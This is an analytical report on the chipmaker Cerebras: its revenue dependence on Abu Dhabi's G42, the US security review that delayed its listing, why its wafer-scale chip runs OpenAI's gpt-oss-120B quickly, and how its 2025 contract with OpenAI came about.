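In July 2023 the two companies announced a plan for nine linked supercomputers called Condor Galaxy. The first contract was worth $100 million and covered three of them, according to *AI Chip Challenger Gains Traction*. The first supercomputer was already running in Santa Clara, California. In March 2024 Cerebras announced the third, with 64 of its new CS-3 machines and as much computing power as the first two combined.

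G42 placed much larger orders that spring. In April 2024 it agreed to buy $300 million worth of hardware, software and services, and in May it committed to another $1.43 billion by February 2025. Cerebras's revenue for all of 2023 had been $78.7 million. G42 also agreed to buy $335 million of Cerebras shares by April 2025, at $14.66 each. Feldman later spoke of a $1 billion order from G42, probably referring to these commitments in round numbers.

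Cerebras needed the money. By the end of 2023 its accumulated losses had reached $661.6 million, not far below the $715 million it had raised from investors. The comparison is rough because accounting losses include expenses that use no cash, such as shares given to employees. Still, with small sales and losses of more than $120 million a year, Cerebras would soon have had to raise money again, probably on bad terms.

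G42 also paid in advance. In 2024 Cerebras made an operating loss of $101.4 million, yet its operations brought in $452 million in cash. Customer prepayments most likely explain the difference, since Cerebras says in its 2026 prospectus that it received "substantial advance payments" from G42 and a related university. A chip company must pay its manufacturers long before it delivers a finished machine, and the prepayments let Cerebras expand production without borrowing.

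According to Feldman, the experience of working with G42 was as useful as the money. A hardware company cannot build a test laboratory as large as its biggest customers' data centers, so some faults appear only after delivery. The G42 work let Cerebras install large clusters, find such faults and reorganize its supply chain. Cerebras also trained and ran models for G42. It could not have credibly offered to supply 750 megawatts if it had only installed a few machines in laboratories.

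Cerebras came to depend on G42 for most of its revenue, with G42 providing 83 percent in 2023 and 85 percent in 2024. G42's share fell to 24 percent in 2025, but the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) in Abu Dhabi provided another 62 percent. Cerebras's accounts list the university and G42 as related parties. Together they provided 86 percent of revenue, so Cerebras was as dependent on Abu Dhabi in the year it signed with OpenAI as it had been the year before.

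### The security review and the first attempt to go public

Cerebras confidentially submitted a draft filing to go public on June 17, 2024, and announced the public version on September 30 (Cerebras, 2024). The Next Platform reported at the time that the company planned to raise roughly $750 million to $1 billion at a valuation of $7 billion to $8 billion.

G42's planned share purchase held up the listing. Cerebras had voluntarily notified the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) of the purchase. The committee, led by the Treasury Department, reviews foreign investments for national security risks. American lawmakers worried about G42's past ties to China and feared that advanced AI technology could reach China through Abu Dhabi.

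In October 2024, Wang, Cherney and Hu reported for Reuters that Cerebras was postponing the listing but still expected approval that year. Cerebras changed the agreement so that G42 would receive non-voting shares, according to NBC Miami's *AI chipmaker Cerebras announces CFIUS clearance, a key step toward IPO*. Cerebras argued that the purchase then no longer needed a review and withdrew its notice.

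The review continued anyway. Executives were waiting for the new Trump administration to fill key posts, according to a Reuters report that CP24 published on March 25, 2025, as *Cerebras IPO further delayed as US national security review drags on* (2025). Six days later, Cerebras said it had resolved "all open issues" with the committee, according to Bloomberg Law's *Chipmaker Cerebras Says US Signs Off on UAE Tie Ahead of IPO* (2025).

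Under separate export rules, Cerebras had needed a government license since October 2023 to send its machines to the United Arab Emirates. It obtained one for its second-generation machine, the CS-2. But as of September 2024, every machine that G42 had bought or ordered was in the United States or going there, so none needed a license. Cerebras therefore had not yet lost any sales because of the export rules, though it warned investors that it could.

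Cerebras did not go public after the committee's approval. On September 30, 2025, it announced that it had raised $1.1 billion from private investors at an $8.1 billion valuation, and on October 3 it withdrew the filing. Renaissance Capital's *AI-focused chip developer Cerebras Systems withdraws estimated $800 million IPO* (2025) notes that Cerebras had not updated its prospectus in the year since filing it. The private round raised more than the $800 million Renaissance Capital had estimated for the listing. It also meant Cerebras did not have to sell shares to the public using old accounts that showed one dominant customer.

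The security review delayed the listing by at least six months, but there is no sign that it delayed a deal with OpenAI. Susan approached Altman in early 2025, around the time the review ended, and OpenAI could rent machines without waiting for the committee's decision. The delay may have mattered indirectly, because a supplier has to build machines and lease data centers before a customer pays for the capacity, and in 2024 Cerebras had neither the proceeds of the listing nor the $1.1 billion.

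G42's position changed again at the end of 2025. It was no longer on Cerebras's list of investors that December, according to Semafor's *Abu Dhabi-based G42 taps out of Cerebras* (2025). But that month Cerebras also gave G42 a warrant to buy almost 1.9 million shares at one cent each, which G42 exercised in January 2026. At the price of the public listing in May, those shares were worth about $344 million.

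### From selling training to selling inference

In the confidential June 2024 draft of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2024), Cerebras could cite results only for training. It wrote that many customers had produced a finished model more than ten times faster than on eight-GPU systems. For inference, it wrote that "we expect our solution to be 10 times faster" than GPUs.

Cerebras opened its inference cloud service in August 2024. By the end of September it was advertising the service as the world's fastest, based on benchmarks with Llama 3.1 70B, a model that Meta had released for anyone to download. But it warned investors that demand for fast inference might "not exist or increase as expected".

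The new service was much easier to try than a training machine. A developer who already used a language model over the internet could send the same requests to Cerebras and pay by the token, without buying hardware or rewriting a training program. A company could also train a model on Nvidia's GPUs and use Cerebras only to run it. This removed the largest technical obstacle to using Cerebras for OpenAI, which had built its training around GPUs.

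The Next Platform treated the change as a retreat, writing that Nvidia had "AI training pretty much locked up" and that the surviving AI chip startups were all moving to inference. Cerebras's founders present it as a return to their original vision of faster AI. But their 2016 pitch to Eclipse was about training models "in days, not months", and weak sales of training machines gave them a strong reason to look for another use for the processor.

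Reasoning models made the change more valuable. OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, in September 2024, about two weeks after Cerebras opened its service. Most of the intermediate steps a reasoning model writes are hidden, so the user has little to read until the answer begins. If the model writes 5,000 hidden tokens before the answer, the user waits 50 seconds at 100 tokens per second, but just over 3 seconds at 1,500.

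Speed also affects the quality of the answer. Reasoning models tend to solve harder problems when they write more intermediate steps, so a developer with slow machines must choose between a better answer and a shorter wait. On a machine 15 times as fast, the model can write 15 times as many hidden tokens in the same time. The developer still has to pay for the extra tokens, and beyond some point more reasoning stops helping.

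Feldman said that demand rose in early 2025 and that Cerebras had been "crushed with demand" ever since. The company's revenue only partly supports this. Customers other than G42 paid about $44 million in 2024, and customers other than G42 and MBZUAI paid about $71 million in 2025. This growth was strong but started from a low base, and some of it may have come from hardware sales. In the 2026 prospectus, Cerebras still described itself as "in the early stages" of earning money from its cloud services. Until it signed with OpenAI, its inference business set speed records and gained customers, but most of the company's revenue still came from Abu Dhabi.

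## Why do OpenAI's models run faster on Cerebras's chip?

To generate one token, a processor has to fetch billions of numbers from memory. GPUs keep those numbers in memory chips beside the processor, while Cerebras keeps them on the processor itself, which can read them thousands of times faster. When OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, Cerebras ran it at about 3,000 tokens per second and reported that this was 15 times as fast as the leading GPU cloud. In 2026 Cerebras was still the fastest service for that model, but it was only about two to five times as fast as the best GPU services and general clouds.

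### How a model writes one token

The numbers are the model's weights, the parameters that its developers adjusted during training. Inference uses them in two stages. In prefill, the processor reads the prompt. It has all of the prompt's tokens from the start, so it can fetch each weight once and apply it to thousands of tokens together. In decode, it writes the answer, and every token requires a full pass through the model:

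1. The processor converts the latest token into a list of numbers. In gpt-oss-120B the list has 2,880 entries.
2. It passes the list through the model's layers in order, 36 of them in gpt-oss-120B. For each layer it fetches weights from memory and multiplies the list by them.
3. In each layer it also reads the KV cache, which holds results stored for earlier tokens in the conversation.
4. After the last layer it scores every token in the vocabulary and selects one.
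5. The selected token becomes the input for the next pass.

With a single user, the processor uses each weight once per pass and then needs another. This puts a ceiling on speed:

tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ bytes read per token

Cerebras gives the example of a model with 70 billion parameters. Each parameter takes up two bytes, so the processor has to move 140 gigabytes for every token.

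A service can generate more tokens per fetch by answering several people at once, but each of them then waits longer. Signal65's *AI On-Premises* (2025) measured this with gpt-oss-120B on one Nvidia H200 GPU. A single user got 190 tokens per second. With 128 users, each got 21, but the GPU generated 2,668 per second in total, 14 times as many as with one user.

Communication between chips also takes time. When engineers split a model across several GPUs, each GPU typically computes part of a layer, and they have to combine their results before any can start the next layer. *A Comparison of the Cerebras Wafer-Scale Integration Technology with Nvidia GPU-based Systems* (2025) identifies the external links between GPUs as a basic difference from Cerebras's design.

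### Inside the WSE-3

The WSE-3 consists of 84 identical blocks in a 12-by-7 grid, with wires running across the lines where a saw would normally cut them apart. About half of the silicon is SRAM, the fast on-chip memory, according to *Cerebras — Faster Tokens Please* (Xie, Nanos and Kan, 2026), a technical study from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis.

The processor has 900,000 working cores and 44 gigabytes of SRAM, so each core has about 49 kilobytes of memory next to it. A core can read that memory at about 23 gigabytes per second, which is slow compared with a GPU's memory. The 21 petabytes per second that Cerebras advertises is the total for all 900,000 cores reading at once.

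Cerebras keeps the cores small so that each manufacturing flaw wastes little silicon. Xie and colleagues report that each wafer has about 970,000 cores, of which Cerebras enables 900,000. For each batch of wafers, Cerebras orders custom masks, the stencils used to print a circuit, for the upper wiring layers so that the wiring avoids the faulty cores. The extra masks are expensive, but nearly every wafer ends up in a working machine.

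Nvidia's B200, the GPU that Cerebras uses for comparison, combines two large chips in one package. It stores a model's weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is stacked beside the chips.

| | WSE-3 | Nvidia B200 package |
|---|---|---|
| Silicon area | 46,225 mm² | about 1,600 mm² |
| Transistors | 4 trillion | 208 billion |
| On-chip memory | 44 GB | about 0.18 GB |
| Bandwidth of the memory holding the weights | 21,000 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
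| Bandwidth to other processors | 0.15 TB/s | 0.9 TB/s |

Cerebras's figure of 2,625 times the bandwidth compares its SRAM with Nvidia's HBM. The B200 also has fast on-chip memory, but far too little to hold a large model, so the comparison is reasonable for this purpose.

The wafer's advantage in arithmetic is much smaller. Cerebras advertises 125 petaflops, or 125 quadrillion calculations per second. *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this "sparse" figure assumes the processor can skip many multiplications by zero, and that Cerebras has published no figure without that assumption. Xie and colleagues put the rate without skipping at 15.6 petaflops. A single B300, a newer Nvidia GPU, reaches 13.5 petaflops, though it calculates with less precise numbers.

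### A worked example with gpt-oss-120B

OpenAI published enough about gpt-oss-120B to calculate the model's maximum speed on each chip. The model is a "mixture of experts" with 116.8 billion parameters. Each layer has 128 groups of weights, called experts, and uses four of them for each token. As a result, only 5.13 billion parameters are active per token, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025).

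The experts contain 114.7 billion parameters, stored at 4.25 bits each. The four active experts out of 128 hold about 3.6 billion of these, which take up 1.9 gigabytes. The other 1.5 billion active parameters handle attention (the step that uses the KV cache) and the final scoring of tokens. At 16 bits each, they take up another 3.1 gigabytes. OpenAI doesn't state the 16 bits directly in the model card, but at that precision the whole model comes to about 65 gigabytes, which matches the file size OpenAI gives.

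The processor therefore reads about 5.0 gigabytes per token, not counting the KV cache:

- **One B200:** 8,000 GB/s ÷ 5.0 GB = 1,600 tokens per second
- **WSE-3:** 21,000,000 GB/s ÷ 5.0 GB = 4,200,000 tokens per second

Measured speeds are far below both ceilings. The H200 in Signal65's test has a bandwidth of 4.8 terabytes per second and a ceiling of about 960 tokens per second. It reached 190 tokens per second, or 20 percent of that ceiling. Cerebras's launch speed of 3,000 tokens per second was less than 0.1 percent of the wafer's ceiling.

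### Why 2,625 times the bandwidth gives about 15 times the speed

According to *Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026), GPUs fall short of their theoretical top speed mainly because of delays between steps. A GPU normally runs a model as thousands of small programs, called kernels, in sequence. Each kernel takes time to start, synchronize and finish, and writes its intermediate results back to HBM. This overhead is minor at ordinary speeds, but at 1,000 tokens per second the GPU has only one millisecond to run all the kernels for each token. GPU memory bandwidth doubles or triples with each generation, but the delay before the first data arrive has not improved.

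Better software can recover part of the loss. Shan and colleagues tested TileRT, which compiles the whole decode stage into one program that runs continuously. On the open model GLM-5, eight B200s running TileRT gave a single user 494 tokens per second, while the best conventional result at the same precision was 136. TileRT reached roughly a third of the ceiling for that model and hardware, which is about 1,500 tokens per second, but it can serve only one request at a time.

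The wafer has different bottlenecks. Its 21 petabytes per second is available only when every core reads at once, but a token goes through the layers one at a time. If each layer had its own area of the wafer, the cores in each area would need about 2 microseconds to read all of their memory, so 36 layers would take up to 75 microseconds. That would lower the maximum speed from 4.2 million tokens per second to about 13,000. Cerebras's actual layout may be better or worse than this, but any design that works through the layers in order loses much of the advertised bandwidth.

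At 3,000 tokens per second, a pass takes 333 microseconds. Reading the weights takes little of that time, and the cores probably spend most of the rest doing arithmetic, sending results across the wafer and waiting for one another. Even faster memory would therefore hardly help.

Faster memory alone would not have sped up the GPU much either. The H200 took 5.3 milliseconds per token, and reading 5.0 gigabytes at full bandwidth takes only 1.0 millisecond. With infinitely fast memory and everything else unchanged, its speed would have risen from 190 to about 240 tokens per second. With a model like gpt-oss-120B, much of Cerebras's gain must come from avoiding the delays between kernels and between chips, although the company credits its speed to memory bandwidth.

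*WaferLLM* (2025), an academic paper, found a similar drop from the theoretical advantage to the practical one. It compared Cerebras's second-generation wafer with Nvidia's A100, a GPU made with the same generation of manufacturing technology. The wafer was 606 times as fast at multiplying a matrix by a list of numbers, the main operation in decode, but 38 times as fast at running a complete model. The researchers blamed the drop on limits in Cerebras's software and hardware and on the design of existing models.

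The advantage also depends heavily on the model. Cerebras's prospectus includes speeds from April 14, 2026, for prompts of 10,000 tokens. On Llama 3.3 70B, a model from Meta, Cerebras reached 2,457 tokens per second and the fastest of four large clouds reached 164, which gives the advertised factor of 15. On gpt-oss-120B, Cerebras reached 1,735 tokens per second and four clouds reached 241 to 458, so Cerebras was 3.8 to 7.2 times as fast. Cerebras measured its own speeds internally, and the other figures come from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis.

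Llama 3.3 70B uses all of its parameters for every token, so the processor reads 140 gigabytes per token, compared with 5 for gpt-oss-120B. Eight B200s can therefore generate at most about 460 tokens per second with Llama, and no scheduling software could bring them near 2,457. The same eight GPUs have a ceiling of 12,800 tokens per second with gpt-oss-120B, which leaves plenty of room for improvement.

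Cerebras ran gpt-oss-120B more slowly than Llama, even though gpt-oss-120B needs 1/28 as much data per token. This is strong evidence that something other than memory bandwidth limits the wafer's speed. Differences in software tuning may also have contributed to the slowdown.

Cerebras's next machine, the CS-4, also has a much larger advertised advantage in bandwidth than in speed. Cerebras revealed it in August 2026. It runs the WSE-3 at twice the clock speed and raises the chip's bandwidth to 43 petabytes per second. *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4* (Xie, Shan and Chu, 2026) reports that Cerebras advertises about 2,000 times the bandwidth of Nvidia's new Rubin GPU but claims to be at most 30 times as fast as GPUs.

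### The launch of August 5, 2025

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B on August 5, 2025, and Cerebras (2025) announced the same day that it was running the model at 3,000 tokens per second. This was the first OpenAI model that Cerebras had run in full. OpenAI had trained it on H100 GPUs from Nvidia, a competitor of Cerebras, so Cerebras had to make it work well on its own hardware. Conversations between engineers during this work later led to contract talks.

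SiliconANGLE's *Cerebras delivers blazing speed for OpenAI’s new open-model* (2025) attributed the figure of 3,000 tokens per second to Cerebras. OpenAI did not endorse the figure in the announcement. Dmitry Pimenov, a product lead at OpenAI, mentioned Cerebras only as one of the company's "deployment partners". Baseten, which runs models on Nvidia GPUs, was another launch partner.

A day later, Cerebras (2025) reported two outside measurements. OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to competing services, had recorded 3,045 tokens per second, "15x faster than the leading GPU cloud". Artificial Analysis had measured 2,700, with the first token arriving after 280 milliseconds. Cerebras didn't give the length of the prompts or the number of people using the service, which had just opened.

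The factor of 15 implies that the leading GPU cloud ran at about 200 tokens per second. GPU services improved quickly. On September 11, Artificial Analysis measured Clarifai at 313 tokens per second, according to a press release on PR Newswire (2025), and Baseten later passed 650 tokens per second.

Baseten describes one of the methods, speculative decoding, for gpt-oss-120B on eight B200 GPUs. A small draft model with about a billion parameters guesses the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the guesses are right, the GPUs produce several tokens while reading the large model's weights only once. The ceilings calculated above assume one token per pass, so this method can exceed them. Cerebras also offers to train draft models for its customers, so the method isn't exclusive to GPUs.

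Two sets of independent measurements from 2026, both by Artificial Analysis, show how much the gap had narrowed. *gpt-oss-120b (high) Benchmarking und Analyse von API-Anbietern* covers the model when it reasons at length before answering, and *gpt-oss-120B (low) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis* covers it when it reasons only briefly. The table leaves out SambaNova and Groq, which also make specialized inference chips. SambaNova was the fastest alternative to Cerebras in the long-reasoning test, at 710 tokens per second.

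| Test of gpt-oss-120B | Cerebras, tokens/s | Fastest GPU service or general cloud, tokens/s | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, OpenRouter | 3,045 | about 200 (implied) | 15 |
| April 2026, Cerebras's prospectus | 1,735 | 458 | 3.8 |
| 2026, long reasoning | 1,851 | 423 (Google Vertex) | 4.4 |
| 2026, short reasoning | 1,652 | 681 (Eigen AI) | 2.4 |

The launch speed is not directly comparable with the later ones. Artificial Analysis has since made 10,000-token prompts its standard test, and longer prompts slow down decode because the processor has a larger KV cache to read. Cerebras's machines were probably also busier in 2026 than in the first days after launch. But GPU services got faster while Cerebras's measured speed fell, so "15×" is a poor description of its advantage on OpenAI's open model in 2026.

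A service can also gain speed by giving up some accuracy, for example by storing the weights less precisely. Cerebras wrote in August 2025 that Artificial Analysis had ranked it joint first on a difficult mathematics test. A broader comparison, Artificial Analysis' *gpt-oss-120b (High) API Provider Benchmarking & Analysis*, with data updated in October 2026, put Cerebras at 92 percent of the accuracy of a reference installation. Microsoft's Azure scored 97 percent, CoreWeave 100 and Google Vertex 78. Artificial Analysis names weight precision and default settings as possible causes, but does not say which applied to Cerebras.

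### Large models need many wafers

OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to fit on a single GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 65 gigabytes at its published precision. Cerebras's WSE-3, the largest chip ever sold, has 44 gigabytes of memory, so running the model at that precision requires at least two WSE-3s.

Cerebras can't solve this by storing some weights off the wafer and loading them when needed, because the connection to the wafer carries only 150 gigabytes per second. Loading 5 gigabytes for each token would take 33 milliseconds, limiting the speed to 30 tokens per second.

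Instead, Cerebras puts the first layers on one wafer, the next on another, and so on. The weights stay where they are, and only the list of 2,880 numbers moves between wafers. That list is about 6 kilobytes, so bandwidth hardly matters. Each transfer between CS-3 machines takes about 5 microseconds, according to Xie and colleagues, so a model on two wafers loses very little time.

Larger models need many more wafers. Llama 3 70B takes four. For DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open model with 1.6 trillion parameters, Xie and colleagues calculated that a service would need at least 20 machines to offer the full context of a million tokens. It would need about 40 machines, costing more than $20 million, to handle 256 requests at once. With 20 wafers, transfers between wafers add about 100 microseconds per token. This would be a fifth of the total time per token at 2,000 tokens per second, the speed Xie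 and colleagues expect from the CS-3 on leading models.

Most of the wafers would also sit idle with only one user, because only one wafer works on a given token at a time. To keep 20 wafers busy, a service needs at least 20 requests in progress. So a large model on Cerebras has to serve many people at once to be economical, although the wafer's main strength is serving a few people very quickly.

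### Long conversations fill the memory

Every request needs its own KV cache, which shares the SRAM with the weights. In gpt-oss-120B, half of the 36 layers store data for the entire conversation, and the other half only for the last 128 tokens. Based on the dimensions in the model card, each token takes about 37 kilobytes if the service stores the cache at 16 bits. The longest conversation the model supports, 131,072 tokens, takes 4.8 gigabytes.

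Two wafers have 88 gigabytes of SRAM, and loading the weights leaves 23 gigabytes free. That is enough for only four maximum-length conversations, or about 60 conversations of 10,000 tokens each. A current Nvidia package with 288 gigabytes of HBM has room for 46 maximum-length conversations.

Cerebras can move inactive caches to a separate computer with 6 terabytes of ordinary memory, but fetching 4.8 gigabytes back over the wafer's connection takes about 32 milliseconds. A user would barely notice one such delay, but the delays add up when the wafers constantly switch between many long conversations.

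Coding agents, the use that interests OpenAI most, produce long conversations because they read many files. Xie and colleagues collected about 432,000 requests from popular coding tools and found a median length of about 96,300 tokens. Almost half exceeded 128,000 tokens, the most that Cerebras offered on its public service in May 2026. The sample may overrepresent heavy users, but it suggests that the limit matters.

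SRAM capacity is also growing slowly. It rose from 18 gigabytes in the first wafer to 40 in the second and 44 in the third, and the CS-4 still has 44. Newer manufacturing processes shrink the circuits for arithmetic but hardly shrink SRAM, so Cerebras would have to give up cores to make room for more memory. It is exploring bonding a second wafer, made of memory, onto the first. Model developers may reduce the need for memory sooner, since recent DeepSeek models compress the KV cache heavily. Xie and colleagues concluded that with enough simultaneous users, Cerebras might be attractive even for models with more than a trillion parameters.

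Cerebras has said that running language models does not require a faster connection off the wafer. That claim is plausible for moving tokens from one wafer to the next, but less so for moving caches. The CS-4 doubles the connection's bandwidth anyway.

### What does a token cost?

In August 2025, Cerebras claimed in a Business Wire announcement to have "the lowest cost per token for OpenAI’s new models". In its August 6 post, it wrote that it offered 16 times the speed of the median GPU cloud "for less than twice the cost", or 8.4 times as much speed per dollar. These claims are hard to reconcile, since a service that costs nearly twice the median can't also be the cheapest.

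Independent data contradict the claim of lowest cost. In October 2026, Artificial Analysis compared how long 15 services took to complete an average task from its test suite and how much they charged. Cerebras was the fastest, at 0.9 minutes, and the most expensive, at $0.76. Azure took 3.8 minutes and cost $0.35, and CoreWeave took 11 minutes and cost $0.07. Compared with the median, Cerebras was about seven times as fast and cost 2.4 times as much. It therefore still offered about three times as much speed per dollar, but not 8.4 times.

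Prices include profit margins and discounts, so they don't show what it costs to run the machines. SemiAnalysis' *Fastest GPU for gpt-oss-120b* estimates that cost for GPUs. By its estimate, when each user gets 50 tokens per second, one B200 processes 44,489 tokens per second in total, including prompts, at a cost of about 1.1 cents per million tokens. When each user gets 330, the same GPU processes only 6,328 and the cost rises to 8 cents, so making the GPU 6.6 times as fast for each user makes each token about seven times as expensive.

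Cerebras's launch posts contain no comparable figure for how many users one machine can serve at full speed. At Cerebras's launch prices, the mix of prompts and answers in the SemiAnalysis test would have cost a customer about 30 cents per million tokens. That is 27 times the estimated cost of running a B200 at the slow setting, but less than four times the cost at the fast setting. The comparison is unfair to Cerebras because it compares Cerebras's selling price with the B200's operating cost, but it shows that the gap depends on the speed users want.

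At low speeds, GPUs have a clear advantage because they have much more memory. Xie and colleagues calculated that 24 CS-3 machines cost as much as five of Nvidia's large GB300 racks. The Cerebras machines would have about 1 terabyte of SRAM in total, while the racks would have about 100 terabytes of HBM, enough to handle far more conversations at once.

Cerebras replies that its design saves money elsewhere. Moving data between chips uses a lot of electricity, and a wafer needs fewer switches and cables than a cluster of GPUs. The energy argument has some independent support. *WaferLLM* found that the older wafer used less energy per token than the A100, with a 1.7-fold advantage when running a complete model. But the tests used smaller models and older hardware, so they don't show how a WSE-3 compares with a B200 serving hundreds of people.

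Cost per token may also be the wrong measure for customers who care most about speed. The AI company Anthropic charged six times the normal price for a fast mode of its Claude Opus 4.6 model that was initially 2.5 times as fast. SemiAnalysis spent 80 percent of its AI budget on that mode in April 2026. If enough customers pay such premiums, a service can make money even when its tokens are expensive to produce.

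It is hard for an operator to predict how many customers will pay more for fast service. Shan and colleagues point out that a company with GPUs can use software to switch them between fast and slow service as demand changes. Wafers are economical only for fast service, so ordering too many leaves a company with expensive idle machines, and ordering too few forces it to turn away the customers who pay most.

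## How did the two companies reach a contract between August and December 2025?

Andrew Feldman says that Sam Altman called him in the middle of summer 2025, that OpenAI's engineers tested Cerebras's machines, and that the companies signed a term sheet on November 26 and the contract on December 24. Securities filings confirm the December 24 date. Feldman is the only source for most of the rest, and he has given more than one account of how it began. OpenAI was short of computing power at the time and wanted faster answers for its coding product than Nvidia's GPUs were providing. On the day OpenAI signed with Cerebras, news broke that Nvidia had made a deal worth roughly $20 billion with Groq, which also made fast inference chips and was another possible supplier to OpenAI.

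### How the talks began

On the day of the announcement, Kachwala and Hu (2026) reported for Reuters, in *OpenAI signs $10 billion computing deal with Nvidia challenger Cerebras*, that the talks had begun in August 2025, according to Feldman. Cerebras had just demonstrated that OpenAI's open models could run more efficiently on its chips than on GPUs, and months of negotiations led to an agreement. Feldman told CNBC much the same, but credited engineers who had been working together on the gpt-oss models.

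He told a different story in May 2026, shortly after Cerebras went public, when Sarah Guo and Elad Gil asked him on their podcast *No Priors* how the deal had come about. According to Hopper's transcript, his account began with a conversation around mid-summer. The other person said that OpenAI had been "trying so hard just to keep up with demand" and now saw the importance of fast inference. Podcast Digest's summary of the interview describes this conversation as a call from Altman. Trials came next, then the term sheet and the contract.

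| Date of Feldman's statement | Source | How the talks began | Signing |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 14, 2026 | Kachwala and Hu, for Reuters | In August, after Cerebras's demonstration | After months of negotiations |
| January 14, 2026 | SiliconANGLE, from CNBC | Conversations between engineers working on gpt-oss | Term sheet just before Thanksgiving |
| January 2026 | insideHPC, from the Wall Street Journal | No date given | "Nearly two months ago" |
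| May 21, 2026 | Podcast Digest, from *No Priors* | Call from Altman in mid-summer, then trials | Term sheet the night before Thanksgiving, contract on December 24 |

The dates given for the start of the talks can all be true. Cerebras was running gpt-oss-120B on August 5, the day OpenAI released it, so Cerebras almost certainly had the model beforehand and was already in contact with OpenAI. A call from Altman in July, followed by commercial talks in August, would fit everything Feldman has said.

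His accounts differ more on who took the first step. In January he said that Cerebras had demonstrated its speed and the talks followed. In May he said that OpenAI had recognized its need for speed before the tests. The venture capital firm Eclipse says its founder raised fast inference with Altman in early 2025, which would make Altman's call a late response to a sales pitch. All three accounts could describe parts of one process, but each credits someone different, and all come from people with a large financial interest in Cerebras.

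OpenAI does not appear to have published its own account of the talks, so Feldman is the only source for the mid-summer call, the trials and the date of the term sheet. In its announcement, OpenAI explained why it wanted fast capacity, but not how the talks went. Bloomberg Law reported that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, commented that day on what the partnership would do for ChatGPT. Altman's later remarks to reporters were about what customers want.

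The best outside evidence is Reuters' *Exclusive-OpenAI is unsatisfied with some Nvidia chips and looking for alternatives* (2026), published on February 2. Eight people familiar with the matter told Reuters that OpenAI had been looking for alternatives since 2025, and two said that it had discussed faster inference chips with Cerebras and Groq. The sources are anonymous and give few dates, but they support Feldman's claim that OpenAI wanted speed. They also add that Cerebras had a rival for the contract, which Feldman left out.

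### Why OpenAI needed more suppliers

Palazzolo and Drew report in *Why OpenAI’s Cerebras Chip Deal Matters* that OpenAI's executives repeatedly told investors and the public that only access to computing power limited the company's revenue growth. The chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, also wrote a blog post about it. The message was convenient for a company raising money to buy more computing power, but it agrees with Feldman's memory of Altman saying in the summer that OpenAI had been struggling just to meet demand.

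In September 2025 Nvidia said it intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, which would use the money to buy Nvidia's chips. The preliminary agreement covered up to 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI signs $10 billion deal with Cerebras Systems*. The 750-megawatt Cerebras contract was 7.5 percent of that maximum. Reuters reported that Nvidia and OpenAI had expected to complete their deal within weeks but were still negotiating in February 2026. One person familiar with the talks said they had slowed because OpenAI's changing product plans had altered the kind of computing it needed.

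OpenAI also signed a deal for AMD's MI450 GPU and was developing its own processor with Broadcom. These agreements could reduce its dependence on Nvidia and perhaps its costs, but they did little to ease the shortage in 2025 because neither chip was on the market yet. OpenAI's agreement with Nvidia was also unfinished.

More GPUs would not necessarily have given each user faster answers either. Speeding up each answer reduces the total number of tokens a GPU produces, whether AMD or Nvidia makes it. That is a serious problem for a company that already has too few GPUs.

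SemiAnalysis's estimates for gpt-oss-120B give an idea of the cost, since raising each user's speed from 50 to 330 tokens per second takes about seven times as many GPUs. Suppose OpenAI ran all its traffic at the slower speed and then wanted to move a tenth of it to the faster one. The whole service would need 60 percent more GPUs:

0.9 + 0.1 × 7 = 1.6

OpenAI's models, software and traffic are different, so the real figure could be much higher or lower. But if OpenAI had used GPUs for fast service, it would have had fewer for its other users. Cerebras could add fast capacity without taking GPUs away from them.

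Cerebras also drew on a partly separate supply chain. TBPN Digest's *Cerebras CEO Andrew Feldman* (2026) summarizes an interview from two days before the announcement, in which Feldman said that demand for GPUs had shifted memory makers' production toward HBM and reduced the supply of ordinary memory. Cerebras's processor uses no HBM, so an HBM shortage would not have delayed its production. Cerebras still needed TSMC, which also makes Nvidia's chips, to manufacture the wafers.

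### OpenAI looks for a faster chip

Seven of Reuters' sources said OpenAI was unhappy with how quickly Nvidia's hardware produced answers for software development and for AI that communicates with other software. One said the problem was especially visible in Codex, OpenAI's coding product, and that staff blamed some of its weakness on GPUs. OpenAI was marketing Codex heavily against Anthropic's Claude. Both Claude and Google's Gemini relied more on Google's TPUs, which Google designed for the calculations that produce answers.

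Altman told reporters on January 30, 2026, that customers using OpenAI's coding models would "put a big premium on speed for coding work", and that the Cerebras deal was one way to meet that demand. He said speed mattered less to casual ChatGPT users. These remarks are the closest OpenAI has come to confirming the anonymous complaints, though Altman was describing what customers would pay for and did not criticize Nvidia.

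The search focused on chips with large amounts of SRAM. One source told Reuters that OpenAI wanted this new hardware to eventually provide about 10 percent of its inference computing. If the 750 megawatts from Cerebras made up all of that 10 percent, OpenAI would be planning for a total of about 7.5 gigawatts of inference. This is only a rough indication of scale, because the source didn't connect the two figures and OpenAI might divide the 10 percent among several suppliers.

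An OpenAI spokesperson told Reuters that Nvidia powered the vast majority of OpenAI's inference and offered the best performance per dollar. OpenAI was still negotiating with Nvidia over an investment of up to $100 billion, so it had a good reason to speak well of the company. Still, the statement doesn't contradict the complaints, which were about speed, not cost. Nvidia also stressed performance and total cost at scale in its own statement.

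According to Feldman, the mid-summer call led to "a set of trials", in which Cerebras was much faster than the competition. He said OpenAI's engineers were surprised and told him they now understood. He gave no measurements and did not say which competitors or models OpenAI tested. The competitors may have included Groq, since OpenAI was also talking to Groq.

It would be useful to know which models OpenAI tested, because gpt-oss-120B was unusually small for a company like OpenAI. It fits on two wafers, while the largest open models take 20 or more. Good results with gpt-oss-120B would have shown that Cerebras could run a model trained on Nvidia's GPUs, but not how well its machines would handle OpenAI's flagship models. Before ordering more than $10 billion of computing, OpenAI probably tested a model closer to those it meant to run, but no source confirms this. By April 2026 the companies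 had at least moved a coding model to Cerebras. Cerebras' *Prospectus Summary* refers to users of Codex-Spark, an OpenAI coding product running on its machines.

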